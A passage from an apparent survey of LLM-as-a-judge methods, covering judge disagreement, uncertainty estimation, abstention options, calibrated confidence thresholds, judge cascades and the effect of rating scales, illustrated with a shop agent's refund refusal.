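Rerunning GPT-OSS helps identify texts that people disagree on, but it misses many of them. People split on 395 of the 1,400 texts. At the rates in the table, GPT-OSS reruns would flag roughly 270 texts, including about 160 of those 395, and miss the other 235 or so. Gemma 3 27B gave the same label in all ten runs on 98% of the texts that divided people.

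A judge can be this steady because reruns only sample its own probabilities. If it gives one verdict a probability of 99%, ten runs will nearly always agree, no matter how people would vote. If a judge has learned to read "unused" only as never worn, it will pass the headphones refusal every time. Rerunning it is like asking one person the same question ten times. For example, Im's customer-service judge almost always repeated its verdict but often contradicted the benchmark.

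A low temperature hides a judge's uncertainty. Suppose a judge that answers in one word gives "yes" a probability of 60% and "no" 40%. At temperature 1 it will answer "no" in about four runs in ten, but at temperature zero it should always answer "yes".

Changing the prompt revealed more about which texts divide people than rerunning the same prompt did. Across prompts, Gemma 3 27B's labels varied almost three times as much on texts that divided people as on texts they agreed on, possibly because removing a definition or rule allowed other readings. Six of the seven models showed this pattern. The exception was Mistral 7B, the oldest, whose labels were unstable on both kinds of text.

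### Several different judges

For the main comparison, Nakamura and colleagues had 13 models label the same texts. They set one person's labels aside and counted a text as clear if the other two people agreed and ambiguous if they did not. In the seven studies with higher human agreement, the models matched the set-aside label on about 89% of clear texts and 66% of ambiguous ones. In the other seven, the figures were 81% and 65%.

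When two people disagree on a yes-or-no question, a third person's answer always creates a two-to-one majority, so the 66% is how often the models agreed with that majority. Copying the label of one of the three people at random would match it 67% of the time, so on these texts a model's label predicted the majority about as well as one person's label did. But the drop from 89% does not prove that these texts were harder for the models, because where "yes" is rare, a judge that always answered "no" would probably also do worse on the ambiguous texts.

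Disagreement among the models is better evidence, because models disagree more where people do. In the studies with better human agreement, the chance that two models' labels differed was 0.075 on texts where people were unanimous and 0.250 where they split. Even where people split, most models usually still gave the same answer. A split of 11 to 2 among 13 models would give 0.26, while a split of two to one among three people gives 0.44.

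Disagreement between models also predicted disagreement among new people. Nakamura and colleagues gave crowd workers the ten texts in each study on which the models had disagreed most and the ten on which they had disagreed least. The workers' disagreement, measured on the same scale, was 0.14 higher for the first group.

A unanimous panel is weaker evidence that an item is clear than its size suggests, because models may share a default reading or make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) attributes this weakness to correlated errors. By a standard formula, n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are worth about n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.44 are therefore worth about two.

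Judges may also disagree because a criterion is unclear, regardless of the item. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had six judges answer six yes-or-no questions about each chatbot response. The table shows the judges' agreement on the English responses as alpha, with raw overlap in parentheses.

| Criterion | Violence, crime and similar harms | Regulated advice and automated decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.90 (95%) | 0.40 (99.8%) |
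| Helpfulness | 0.78 (90%) | 0.19 (90%) |
| Safety | 0.60 (92%) | −0.04 (74%) |
| Warnings | 0.52 (81%) | 0.13 (82%) |
| Explanation | 0.52 (77%) | 0.54 (77%) |
| Cultural sensitivity | 0.03 (54%) | 0.19 (85%) |

Much of the disagreement about the safety of regulated advice seems to come from one judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, which marked most of these responses unsafe on the grounds that a chatbot should not give such advice. GPT-4o mini gave every response the same safety label in all six languages. Disagreement this broad suggests that the rubric did not specify whether giving such advice is acceptable at all, and it cannot be used to identify the difficult items.

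Vishnubhotla and colleagues also measured each judge's self-consistency, meaning whether its verdicts stayed the same after translation or paraphrase. This is different from rerunning the judge on identical text. When they paraphrased the regulated-advice responses, alpha for safety ranged from 0.08 to 0.65 across judges. But some paraphrases made a recommendation stronger or more cautious, which could reasonably change whether it is safe.

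Stable differences in what judges prioritize can explain why each judge's verdicts are consistent across runs but differ from other judges' verdicts. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 21 judges compare about 50,000 pairs of responses, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity and detail. Judges that picked different overall winners still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. For instance, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two home-workout plans, although all of them found the same plan more specific and nearly all found the other more insightful.

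The researchers estimated each judge's priorities with a simple model:

P(judge prefers A) = σ(b + w · d)

In this formula, d lists the judge's verdicts on the attributes, w lists the weight of each attribute, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a probability. For the same judge, weights estimated from separate halves of the data were very similar, with a reliability of 0.91 to 0.99. The average correlation between different judges' weights was only 0.61.

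Seven people showed a similar pattern on 21 contested pairs, agreeing on 58% of the overall comparisons and 93% of the attribute comparisons. The attribute figures for the judges somewhat overstate their agreement because they exclude verdicts that changed with the order of the responses. When judges picked different winners, they agreed on factual accuracy only 64% of the time, so some of their disagreements were about facts.

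### Predicting how people would divide

An evaluator can also ask a judge directly how many people out of 100 would call the refusal fair. In *Bridging the Gap*, Muscato, Li and colleagues (2025) tried this with four small open models on hate speech and other abusive language. Telling the models to consider several perspectives helped them predict the majority label, but they struggled to reproduce the range of individual opinions.

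Sampling many answers from a model does not recover the range of human answers either. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked each model 40 times which emotion each of 2,000 Reddit comments expressed. The variation in a model's answers had a correlation of only 0.20 to 0.24 with how much people disagreed. A much smaller model trained on human emotion labels reached 0.47. Raising the temperature from zero to one made GPT-5.4 mini's answers more varied but left its correlation at about 0.21.

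Each comment had only three to five human labels, so the spread of those labels is uncertain. The smaller model may also have trained on some of the test comments. The large models' answers differed considerably from people's even on comments where all the human labelers agreed, so part of the gap comes from the models mislabeling comments.

These results conflict less with those of Nakamura and colleagues than they may seem to. A panel of models can identify which texts are more likely to divide people without predicting how people will divide. The tasks also differ, since answering a yes-or-no question by written rules leaves less to interpretation than choosing among 28 emotion categories.

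Validating judges against a combined human label hides this weakness. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), which tests judges on software tasks, finds that this kind of validation often makes judges appear to match or surpass people when raters disagree. Combining the labels removes the differences between raters, so a judge that follows the majority can beat an individual rater even if its judgments don't reflect how divided the raters were.

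An explicit "uncertain" option gives a somewhat better signal. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), models chose it more often on questions where three human annotators agreed less. But for most models, the most common mismatch was that the model answered "uncertain" when the annotator had taken a side.

### Separating ignorance from disagreement

An LLM judge can be uncertain about an item because people disagree about it (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the judge lacks information about what they think (epistemic uncertainty). Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, separates the two because collecting more human labels can reduce epistemic uncertainty but cannot resolve disagreement among people.

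Lail's method takes the judge's prediction of how people would divide, q, and treats it as worth a certain number of human labels, λ, called the trust. If people have already supplied n labels, with c of them for a given option, the estimated share for that option is:

m = (λq + c) / (λ + n)

Suppose the judge predicts that 80% of people would say the refusal follows the policy. If the prediction has a trust of 5, it counts as four labels for and one against. If ten people then split evenly, the new estimate is (4 + 5) / 15, or 60%. A regression on the labels already collected sets the trust for each item, using features such as the item's similarity to labeled items.

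The total uncertainty is the entropy of the estimated shares, which divides exactly into two parts:

H(m) = E[H(p)] + I(y; p)

Here p is the true but unknown division of opinion, and y is the next human label. E[H(p)] is the expected disagreement among people, and I(y; p) is how much one more label would reveal about p. The table gives these values, in bits, for an item on which the judge predicts an even split with a trust of 5.

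| Human labels so far | Total uncertainty | Disagreement | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| 5 yes, 5 no | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 50 yes, 50 no | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

An evaluator who sent the items with the highest total to experts would treat these three the same, although another label would help much more with the first than with the last.

Lail first tested the method on 500 simulated three-sided dice with known biases. GPT-5.6 Terra read descriptions of the dice that ranged from uninformative to precise and predicted the results of 100 rolls. The estimate of ignorance had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the actual error and only 0.08 with the true randomness of the die. The estimate of disagreement had a rank correlation of −0.12 with the error and 0.45 with the randomness. As Lail revealed more rolls, the estimated ignorance fell from 0.190 to 0.052, while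 the estimated disagreement hardly changed.

The judge's stated confidence was useless for this purpose. On a scale from 0 to 100, it averaged 91 when the description contained no information and 15 when the description made the predictions almost perfect.

The second test used ChaosNLI, a set of 3,113 sentence pairs, each labeled by 100 people for whether one sentence follows from the other. The judge's predicted distributions were about three times as far from the human ones as sampling error would explain, yet its stated confidence averaged above 90. Lail gave the method zero to ten human labels per item and compared rules for choosing which 10% of items should get another label. Ranking items by ignorance removed 15.0 units of error, 83% more than the 8.2 removed by ranking them by total uncertainty.

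But choosing the items with the fewest labels removed 14.3 units, about as much as the method did. The method had assigned nearly the same trust to every prediction, so its ranking mostly followed the label counts. The dice results show that the separation can work, but the human data do not yet show that it can find the items a judge misunderstands. The same estimates could help decide when a judge should abstain.

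### Rewrite the instructions or keep the disagreement

Clearer instructions may remove disagreement that more labels cannot. Nakamura and colleagues tried this with a study of advice to US leaders during Cold War crises, where the task was to decide whether each text mainly concerned an adversary's politics or military matters. With more detailed rules and examples, agreement among the three people rose from an alpha of about 0.27 to 0.64. Most recent models also agreed better with people, although two small models did worse.

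The same three people labeled the same texts both times, and one of them had written the new rules, so practice may account for some of their improvement. The models had no memory of the first round, which makes their gains more convincing, but the evidence still comes from only one set of instructions.

Based on this evidence, Nakamura and colleagues recommend that evaluators first treat disagreement as a fault in the instructions. They advise reviewing the texts on which the models disagree and revising the rules until clearer wording no longer helps.

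In *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?* (2026), Park, Yang and Vaniushkina argue for keeping disagreement between judges. Three models rewrote about 2,000 news articles as summaries and as stories told by an assigned narrator, such as a victim or a neighbor. For each text, the two models that had not written it judged whether it distorted the facts and whether the narrator's viewpoint justified the change.

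The judges disagreed about distortions of who did what to whom in 65.9% of cases that involved the perpetrator's responsibility and in 2.7% of other cases. Part of this gap may come from how the cases were grouped. Judges named whose responsibility was at stake only when they found a distortion, so cases where both found nothing seem to fall in the second group.

The three researchers then independently relabeled 50 cases that had divided the judges. In 32 of them, the judges had disagreed about whether a distortion had occurred, and the researchers were unanimous on 13 (kappa 0.38). In the other 18, the judges had disagreed about whether the change was warranted, and the researchers were unanimous on only 2 (kappa −0.07). One researcher considered 15 of those 18 changes warranted, and another only 2.

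Park and colleagues conclude that people reached similar views on whether a distortion was present, but not on whether it was justified. However, a kappa of 0.38 is only modest agreement, and 18 cases is a very small sample. The researchers also did not relabel any cases on which the judges had agreed, so the study cannot show that disagreement between judges predicts disagreement between people. It does show that people can remain divided on such cases after reading the relevant passages closely. Park and colleagues publish every judge's verdict separately because a majority label would hide the division.

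The judges' prompt already had a rule about narrators, which was that no viewpoint justifies changing who did what to whom. Some judges may have failed to apply it or been unsure whether a particular change fell under it. A clearer, stricter rule might produce more agreement, but it would do so by deciding how much freedom a narrator should have, which is what the researchers disagreed about.

The two positions differ less in practice than they seem to. Nakamura and colleagues accept that some texts will stay ambiguous even with good instructions. They warn that forcing these texts into a category can raise agreement while making the measurement less valid, and they recommend reporting a range of possible results instead. Park and colleagues wrote detailed definitions before they measured any disagreement.

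If someone has the authority to settle what the rule means, it seems sensible to try rewriting it first. New raters should then test the revised wording, because the people who wrote it already know what they meant. If the new raters understand the rule but still disagree about whether the refusal was fair, the evaluator should keep their separate answers.

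## Letting the judge decline to score

Suppose the judge's prompt includes the headphones refusal but not the photograph that would show whether the headphones are worn. A judge limited to "follows policy" and "breaks policy" has to guess, and its guess looks like any other verdict in the results. If the evaluator adds a "cannot assess" option, the judge can abstain by reporting that its prompt doesn't contain enough information to score the item.

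A judge may also have all the information it needs but be unsure which verdict people would give. It usually gives a verdict anyway, and a separate rule discards that verdict if the judge's confidence is too low. Finding the photograph would supply the missing information, while a better judge or a human rater might settle the uncertain item.

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the AI agent being judged, rather than the judge, abstains when it should. Each of its 263 pairs contains a task that the agent should carry out and a nearly identical one that it should refuse or query, for example because the instructions conflict. An LLM judge decides whether the agent's final message amounts to abstaining. If the task involves changing something, a second check confirms that the agent did not act first, for instance by canceling a flight before discovering that it could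 not book another. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks in a pair correctly 59.5% of the time.

In that benchmark, "the agent abstained" is a definite verdict, and it is the right outcome on half the tasks. An evaluator who used the same code for this verdict and for the judge's own abstentions could accidentally drop the agent's correct refusals from the score.

### Counting abstentions within one item

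*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents an open-source framework that asks the judge about each rubric criterion separately. For a yes-or-no criterion, the judge answers MET, UNMET or CANNOT_ASSESS. The default prompt tells it to use CANNOT_ASSESS rarely, for problems such as missing attachments or garbled text, and not when it can make a reasonable inference.

The evaluator chooses how to count a criterion that the judge could not assess:

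- SKIP, the default, removes the criterion from the calculation.
- ZERO gives it a value of 0.
- PARTIAL gives it partial credit, such as 0.5.
- FAIL treats it as a failure.

ZERO and FAIL have the same effect on a criterion that describes something desirable. But when a criterion describes an error, it has a negative weight, so ZERO means no penalty and FAIL means the full penalty.

In the scoring formula, wᵢ is the weight of criterion i. Its value vᵢ is 1 if the criterion is met, 0 if it is unmet, and whatever the chosen rule assigns if the judge abstained. For the criteria that remain after any skipping, S is the sum of vᵢwᵢ, W₊ is the sum of the positive weights, and W₋ is the sum of the negative weights with their signs removed. Then:

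- score = S / W₊, if any positive weights remain
- score = 1 + S / W₋, if only negative weights remain
- score = 0, if no weights remain

The framework raises results below 0 to 0 and lowers results above 1 to 1.

Suppose a judge scores the headphones refusal without seeing the shop's policy:

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the returns policy | 5 | CANNOT_ASSESS |
| Gives a reason | 3 | MET |
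| Is polite | 2 | MET |
| Misstates the policy | −4 | CANNOT_ASSESS |

The four rules give very different scores:

| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| SKIP | (3 + 2) / 5 | 1.00 |
| PARTIAL | (2.5 + 3 + 2 − 2) / 10 | 0.55 |
| ZERO | (3 + 2) / 10 | 0.50 |
| FAIL | (3 + 2 − 4) / 10 | 0.10 |

By default, the refusal gets a perfect score because only the criteria about its manner still count, even though it may have broken the policy and misquoted it. Publishing the share of the weight that the judge could assess would warn readers.

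When the judge skips criteria, the score can be a poor measure of the reply. If the reply arrived garbled and the judge skipped all four criteria, the score would be 0, the same as for a reply that failed them all. If the judge could establish only that the reply did not misstate the policy, the score would be 1, because a rubric with only penalties starts from 1.

Such zeros also distort averages. If 90 items score 0.8 each and the judge skips every criterion on 10 more, the mean is 0.72 with the zeros and 0.80 without them. It seems better to record those 10 items as unscored and decide how to treat them when calculating the system's overall score.

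### Counting abstentions across a test set

Suppose a judge scores two systems on the same 100 items. System A gets 60 passes, 20 fails and 20 abstentions. System B gets 66 passes and 34 fails.

| How abstentions count | System A | System B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped | 60 / 80 = 75% | 66% | A |
| Half credit | 70 / 100 = 70% | 66% | A |
| Zero | 60 / 100 = 60% | 66% | B |

The verdicts are the same in every row, so the choice of rule decides which system comes out ahead.

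The evaluator can avoid choosing by reporting bounds. If all 20 unscored items would have failed, A's pass rate is 60%, and if all would have passed, it is 80%. In general:

- lower bound = passes / all items
- upper bound = (passes + abstentions) / all items

The gap between the bounds equals the share of items on which the judge abstained, which is 1 minus its coverage. Here coverage is 80% for A and 100% for B. B's 66% falls inside A's range, so these verdicts do not show which system is better.

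A is ahead if more than six of its 20 unscored items would have passed. People could score those 20 items to find out. A larger test set wouldn't narrow the bounds if the judge abstained at the same rate. The bounds assume that the judge's other verdicts are correct and that each unscored item has a correct verdict. The second assumption is false for items that are indeterminate even with all the facts.

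Skipping assumes that the unscored items would have passed at the same rate as the scored ones, which for A means 15 of the 20. The resulting error is:

overstatement = (1 − coverage) × (pass rate on scored items − pass rate on unscored items)

If only five of the 20 skipped items would have passed, A's true pass rate is 65%, just below B's. Skipping them overstates A's rate by 10 points, which is the share of items skipped (0.20) times the difference in pass rate between scored and skipped items (0.75 − 0.25).

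There is some evidence that raters abstain more often on harder items. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians did so under a rubric that told them to abstain when they lacked the expertise for a confident judgment. The two LLM raters that came closest to the physicians' ratings never abstained.

Items that are hard to judge probably tend to be hard for the target system too, because a confused reply is harder to score than a clear one. Skipping also rewards vague replies. If ten of A's 20 failed replies had been too vague to assess, its score would have risen from 75% to 86% without any reply getting better.

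Counting abstentions as zero removes that reward, but it also penalizes a system when the judge abstains because the evaluator left information out of the judge's prompt. A zero is easier to defend when the reply lacks something the task required.

### How judges use the option

Judges don't reliably abstain when evidence is missing. In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) had judges rate answers to questions about images on a scale of 1 to 10. They then blacked out the image, deleted the question, or did both, and left the answer unchanged. In a follow-up, three judges could return N/A if they could not evaluate the answer. The table shows how often they returned N/A.

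| Change | GPT-5 mini | Qwen3-VL 8B | LLaVA-Critic 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image blacked out | 9% | 16% | 5% |
| Question deleted | 52% | 51% | 4% |
| Both | 87% | 96% | 20% |
| Unrelated image substituted | 4% | 45% | 9% |
| Harmless changes | 0% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

The judges almost never abstained after harmless changes, such as small alterations to the image. But when only the image was missing, they scored most of the answers, perhaps because a sensible question with a plausible answer gave little sign of a problem. Some of those scores may be defensible, although Lee and colleagues had tried to keep only questions that required the image. One of the paper's examples asks about an angle in a circle, and a judge could largely check the answer from geometry alone.

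The N/A option did not improve the scores that judges still gave. When the image and question were both removed, GPT-5 mini lowered its scores by 34% of the maximum possible if it had to score every item. With N/A available, it lowered the remaining scores by only 15%. At that rate, an answer that earned a 9 with full evidence would still get about 7.8 without the image and question. The judge seems to have abstained on the items it would otherwise have marked down.

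Lee and colleagues conclude that the lack of an N/A option did not distort their main results much, partly because the three judges chose N/A for only 7% to 26% of the altered items when it was offered. Those rates include items with harmless changes, which gave the judges no reason to abstain. When the image, the question or both were missing, the rates were 10% to 54%.

Telling GPT-5 mini to examine each input in turn helped with missing images. The average reduction in its scores rose from 11% to 37% of the maximum, although its scores became slightly less stable after harmless changes. Gemini 3 Pro's reduction was 91% in the main experiment without this instruction, so stronger judges may also be better at abstaining, but the follow-up did not include them.

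Text judges abstain even less. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three inexpensive LLM judges with two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. The judges applied rubric criteria to outputs that people had already rated. On two benchmarks with yes-or-no criteria, 1,225 judgments in all, no judge chose CANNOT_ASSESS. On criteria with ordered levels, they chose "Cannot assess / not applicable" about 1% of the time or less. The second wording may have led to more abstentions, but the benchmarks also differed.

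Most of these abstentions were on one criterion, whether a chatbot could recover from its own errors. This has no clear answer if the chatbot made none. Human raters could also choose N/A and did so in 29 of 125 ratings, usually noting that there had been no error. Jev abstained on 17 of the 25 dialogues, including all seven in which at least two people had chosen N/A. The LLM judges abstained on 11 to 20.

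Jev answered "No" on the other eight dialogues, although the gold label for all of them was "Somewhat" or "Yes". The label averaged only the ratings of people who had not chosen N/A, most of whom had presumably seen an error. It therefore reflects how well the chatbot recovered in the view of people who thought it had made an error, which is a narrower question than the one the judge was asked.

In another dataset, HelpSteer2, human annotators had to rate the correctness of every reply. Jev abstained on eight of these replies, most of which contained little to check. One was a list of wacky superpowers, and another was just "You're welcome!" and a line about being glad to have helped. The annotators gave six of the eight the top rating, which is for replies with all pertinent facts and no errors. At least one abstention was unreasonable, because the reply named real breweries that a judge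 could have checked.

A judge can reasonably abstain on a reply that makes no factual claims, but the human labels provide no way to credit it for doing so. Rao and Callison-Burch leave abstentions out of the accuracy figures. On the dialogues with the error-recovery criterion, Jev's accuracy is therefore calculated from 208 judgments, compared with 225 for a version of Jev that could not abstain. To keep comparisons fair, Rao and Callison-Burch compare two judges only on items that both scored.

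### Calibrating a confidence threshold

An abstention option works only if the judge notices a problem. The alternative is to set a threshold for the judge's confidence and discard every verdict below it. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes such a procedure by its coverage and its error rate on the cases it accepts. In selective judging, the evaluator sets a maximum error rate and then tries to cover as many items as possible without exceeding it.

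Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, do this for pairwise comparisons in these steps:

1. Collect a calibration set of comparisons with human labels. Most of the experiments used 500.
2. Run the judge on each comparison and record its verdict and confidence. To estimate confidence, the researchers prompt the judge up to five times with different examples of human preferences and average its probabilities.
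3. Start with a very strict threshold, such as 0.999, and count how often the accepted verdicts disagree with the human labels.
4. Calculate an upper limit on the true rate of disagreement that allows for the size of the sample.
5. Lower the threshold step by step, and keep the last value before the limit exceeds the tolerated rate, α.
6. On new comparisons, accept the verdict if the judge's confidence reaches the threshold, and otherwise abstain.

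For n accepted verdicts with k disagreements, the upper limit in step 4 is the largest rate R that satisfies:

P(Bin(n, R) ≤ k) ≥ δ

Here Bin(n, R) is the number of disagreements in n comparisons if the true disagreement rate is R, and δ is the risk the evaluator will accept of getting an unlucky calibration set. Suppose α and δ are both 10% and a threshold accepts 200 verdicts. It passes the test with up to 14 disagreements, or 7%. With 20 disagreements, it would meet the 10% target on the calibration set but fail the test, because that leaves no margin for luck.

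The promise is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration set:

P(judge matches human label | judge gives a verdict) ≥ 1 − α

At least nine in ten calibration sets should yield a threshold at which the judge matches the human label on at least 90% of the verdicts it gives.

The margin made a large difference in an experiment on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. With a target of 85% agreement, the full method met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data and covered 63% of comparisons. Choosing GPT-4's threshold from the observed disagreement alone met the target in 54% of splits. Accepting every verdict that GPT-4 gave a probability of at least 85% covered 95% of comparisons but met the target in 0.1% of splits.

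*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) changes both how confidence is measured and what is guaranteed. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and SCOPE averages the two probabilities that response A is better. If the judge gives A 0.9 when it comes first and 0.3 when it comes second, the average is 0.6, which is close to an even split, so SCOPE treats the verdict as uncertain. The method requires access to the judge's probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide.

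SCOPE then picks the most lenient threshold for which the calibration set satisfies:

errors among accepted verdicts − α × accepted verdicts ≤ −1

With α at 10% and 200 accepted verdicts, SCOPE's rule allows 19 errors, compared with 14 under Jung and colleagues' rule. SCOPE can therefore accept more verdicts, but its guarantee is weaker because it limits only the error rate averaged over all possible calibration sets, not how often a particular set produces a threshold that is too lenient. In the experiments with a 10% limit, average error rates were 9.7% to 9.9%, so many individual splits probably exceeded 10%. Jung and colleagues' stronger guarantee is more useful to an evaluator who calibrates only once.

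The results of Badshah and colleagues also show how much requiring a lower error rate reduces coverage. The table gives the coverage of one judge, Llama 3.1 70B, on MT-Bench.

| Permitted error rate | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 7% | 54% | 79% | 95% | 100% |

When this judge scored every comparison, it disagreed with the human label on 24.5% of them. Lowering the error rate to 10% meant declining to score almost half of the comparisons, and lowering it to 5% meant declining almost all of them. A stronger judge would score more comparisons at the same error rate, but it would still have to decline more of them to lower that rate.

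Both guarantees assume that the calibration set and the new items are drawn at random from the same pool. When Jung and colleagues calibrated on some chatbots' responses and tested on others', the method still met its targets in more than 90% of runs. A policy change could do more damage, because it can change which verdicts are correct. A shop that redefines "unused", for example, would need to calibrate again.

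The guarantees also apply to the accepted verdicts as a whole, not to each type of case. If a fifth of those verdicts involve disputes like the headphones refusal, a judge could agree with people on 98% of the routine cases but only 58% of the disputes and still reach 90% agreement overall.

### Passing doubtful items to another judge

Items that one judge declines can go to another. Jung and colleagues start with a small model, Mistral 7B, and move to GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4 whenever a judge's confidence falls below the threshold calibrated for it. If GPT-4's confidence is also too low, the system abstains. With the 85% target for agreement with people, GPT-4 gave only 17.5% of the verdicts. A cheaper setup with an 80% target gave verdicts on 78% of comparisons, for about a fifth of the cost of using GPT-4 on everything. GPT-4 without abstention agreed with people on 78% of comparisons, just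 short of that target.

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* points out that once a second judge takes over the declined items, what matters is the output of the whole system. Such a cascade can be more accurate than its final judge only if the earlier judges get some items right that the final judge would get wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch found few such items when Jev was the first judge. On 84 of Jev's most confident errors on criteria with ordered levels, the three LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent.

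Cascades from either decision model to these LLM judges beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight. They were more useful for saving money, since on most of the benchmarks a cascade could match the best LLM judge for less than half the cost.

Some of those shared errors may not be mistakes. Several people had rated 72 of the 84 items, and they disagreed with one another on 62 of those.

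The reason a judge declines an item should determine who handles it next. If a photograph is missing, the evaluator may be able to find it, but a stronger judge can't. A medical answer that the judge cannot check should go to a physician, and a dispute over what "unused" means should go to whoever writes the shop's policy. An abstention alone doesn't show which case applies, so it helps to ask the judge for the reason. Autorubric already requires a short explanation with every verdict.

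### What the promise means when people disagree

The guarantee each method offers is agreement with a human label, so it depends on how the evaluator obtained that label. Jung and colleagues use the majority vote when several people rated an item and one person's choice when only one did. Badshah and colleagues leave out comparisons that people called a tie, which removes some of the items with the least clear answers before calibration.

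Suppose 60% of shoppers would call the headphones refusal fair. A random panel of five would still mostly say "unfair" about 32% of the time. A judge that always gave the more popular answer would be wrong on nearly a third of such items, or on 40% if each label came from one person. No judge could reach 90% agreement on a test set of such items. The calibration would force a judge to abstain on nearly all of them, even if it could predict exactly what share of shoppers would give each answer.

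Judges abstain more often on contested items, but their abstentions only loosely match human disagreement. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human ratings for each item in a sample from Chatbot Arena. On average, 90% of raters sided with the majority on items the judges scored, compared with 82% on items they declined. If people had voted at random, the figure would have been 69% to 75%. People therefore agreed fairly well on many of the items the judges declined, and probably disagreed on some of the items the judges scored.

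The promise treats a three-to-two vote the same as a unanimous one because the calibration uses majority labels, but it could use others. An evaluator who had collected response sets, as Guerdan and colleagues recommend, could count a verdict as an error only if few people considered it reasonable. Neither verdict on the headphones refusal would then count as an error. The promise would be that most accepted verdicts are reasonable, which seems closer to what an evaluator wants on such items.

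A guarantee about individual verdicts also does not ensure that a system's overall score is accurate. Suppose a judge scores 63% of comparisons and one system wins 60% of those. Even if every accepted verdict is correct, that system's share of all comparisons could be anywhere from 38% to 75%. If the two systems are evenly matched on the comparisons the judge declined, its true share is about 56%, and reporting 60% exaggerates its lead.

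## Labels with more than two levels

Evaluators often add a "partial" label to yes-or-no verdicts, or use a five-point scale or a score from 0 to 100, so that raters can describe quality in more detail. These extra levels help less with ambiguity than one might expect.

| Scale | What a rater can record | What stays unclear about an ambiguous item |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Which side of a line the reply falls on | Whether the other verdict was also reasonable |
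| Fail, partial or pass | That the reply has merit but falls short | Whether "partial" describes the reply or the rater's doubt |
| Better, tie or worse | That neither reply is better | Whether both are good, both are bad, or the rater couldn't tell |
| Five points | Degrees of good and bad | What a 3 means, and whether two raters' 4s are equal |
| 0 to 100 | Small differences between replies | Whether 60 is a firm view or a compromise between 20 and 100 |

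A pass-or-fail scale gives more detail when several people rate each item. If ten raters split six to four, their labels show that the item is contested. If all ten can choose "partial" instead, their labels may not show this.

### What a middle label can mean

Suppose a judge gives "partial" to three of the shop agent's replies. In the first, the agent paid the refund but gave the customer the wrong deadline. In the second, the agent refused a refund, and the judge never saw the photograph of the headphones. In the third, the photograph shows clean ear pads, but the customer has worn the headphones once, so the verdict depends on the definition of "unused".

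A judge can label three replies "partial" for three different reasons. The first reply is mediocre, so half credit is reasonable. The second has a correct verdict, but the judge needs more evidence to determine it. The third deserves full credit under one reading of the policy and none under the other, so the policy needs to be clearer. An evaluator who sees only the three labels can't tell what to fix.

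People also choose middle options for different reasons. According to *If Gordon Allport was right*, a paper on personality questionnaires, a "neutral" answer can mean "it depends" or "I have no idea", or that the person did not understand the statement. *The TRAPD approach as a method for questionnaire translation* describes a test of a German questionnaire with statements such as "Staff respect me as an individual". Some patients chose the middle option, "undecided", because the statement was true of about half the staff. One pointed out that he was not undecided. The researchers renamed the option "partly", and the problem did not come up in the next round, but a patient who was undecided now had no suitable answer.

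LLM judges can also misread the midpoint of a scale. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten recent models rate the sentiment and toxicity of sentences on several scales, then converted all the scores to a range of 1 to 7. On a scale from −3 to 3, the judges rated toxicity 0.31 points higher than people did on average. On the other scales, the average bias was only 0.10 to 0.13 points in either direction. The researchers suggest that the judges probably read zero as "neutral", although on this scale it means moderately toxic. The −3 to 3 scale didn't cause this problem for sentiment, where zero does mean neutral. More detailed prompts reduced the problem.

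The simplest solution is to give the middle label one meaning and add separate options for its other meanings. "Partial" could mean that the reply meets some of the stated requirements, "cannot assess" that evidence is missing, and "depends on the policy" that both verdicts are defensible. This is another way to make a task fully specified, as Guerdan and colleagues use the term.

### Comparing 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100

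Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether the range of a scale affects how well LLM judges agree with people. Twelve graduate students scored 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on each of three scales, in random order and with about a week or more between sessions. Six LLM judges, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the small Mistral 7B, scored the same items on the same scales.

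To measure agreement, the researchers used the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which estimates this ratio:

ICC = V(items) / (V(items) + V(raters) + V(error))

V(items) is the variance between items, V(raters) is the variance from some raters scoring higher than others overall, and V(error) is the remaining disagreement. In this comparison, the two "raters" are the students' average score and the judges' average score. An ICC of 1 means the two averages match on every item. If the judges ranked the items in the same order as the students but scored each one a point higher, the ICC would be below 1.

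| Benchmark | What raters scored | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B | Similarity of two sentences | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| ToxiGen | Toxicity | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| MoralChoice | Responses to moral dilemmas | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| SummEval | Quality of summaries | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness of answers | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
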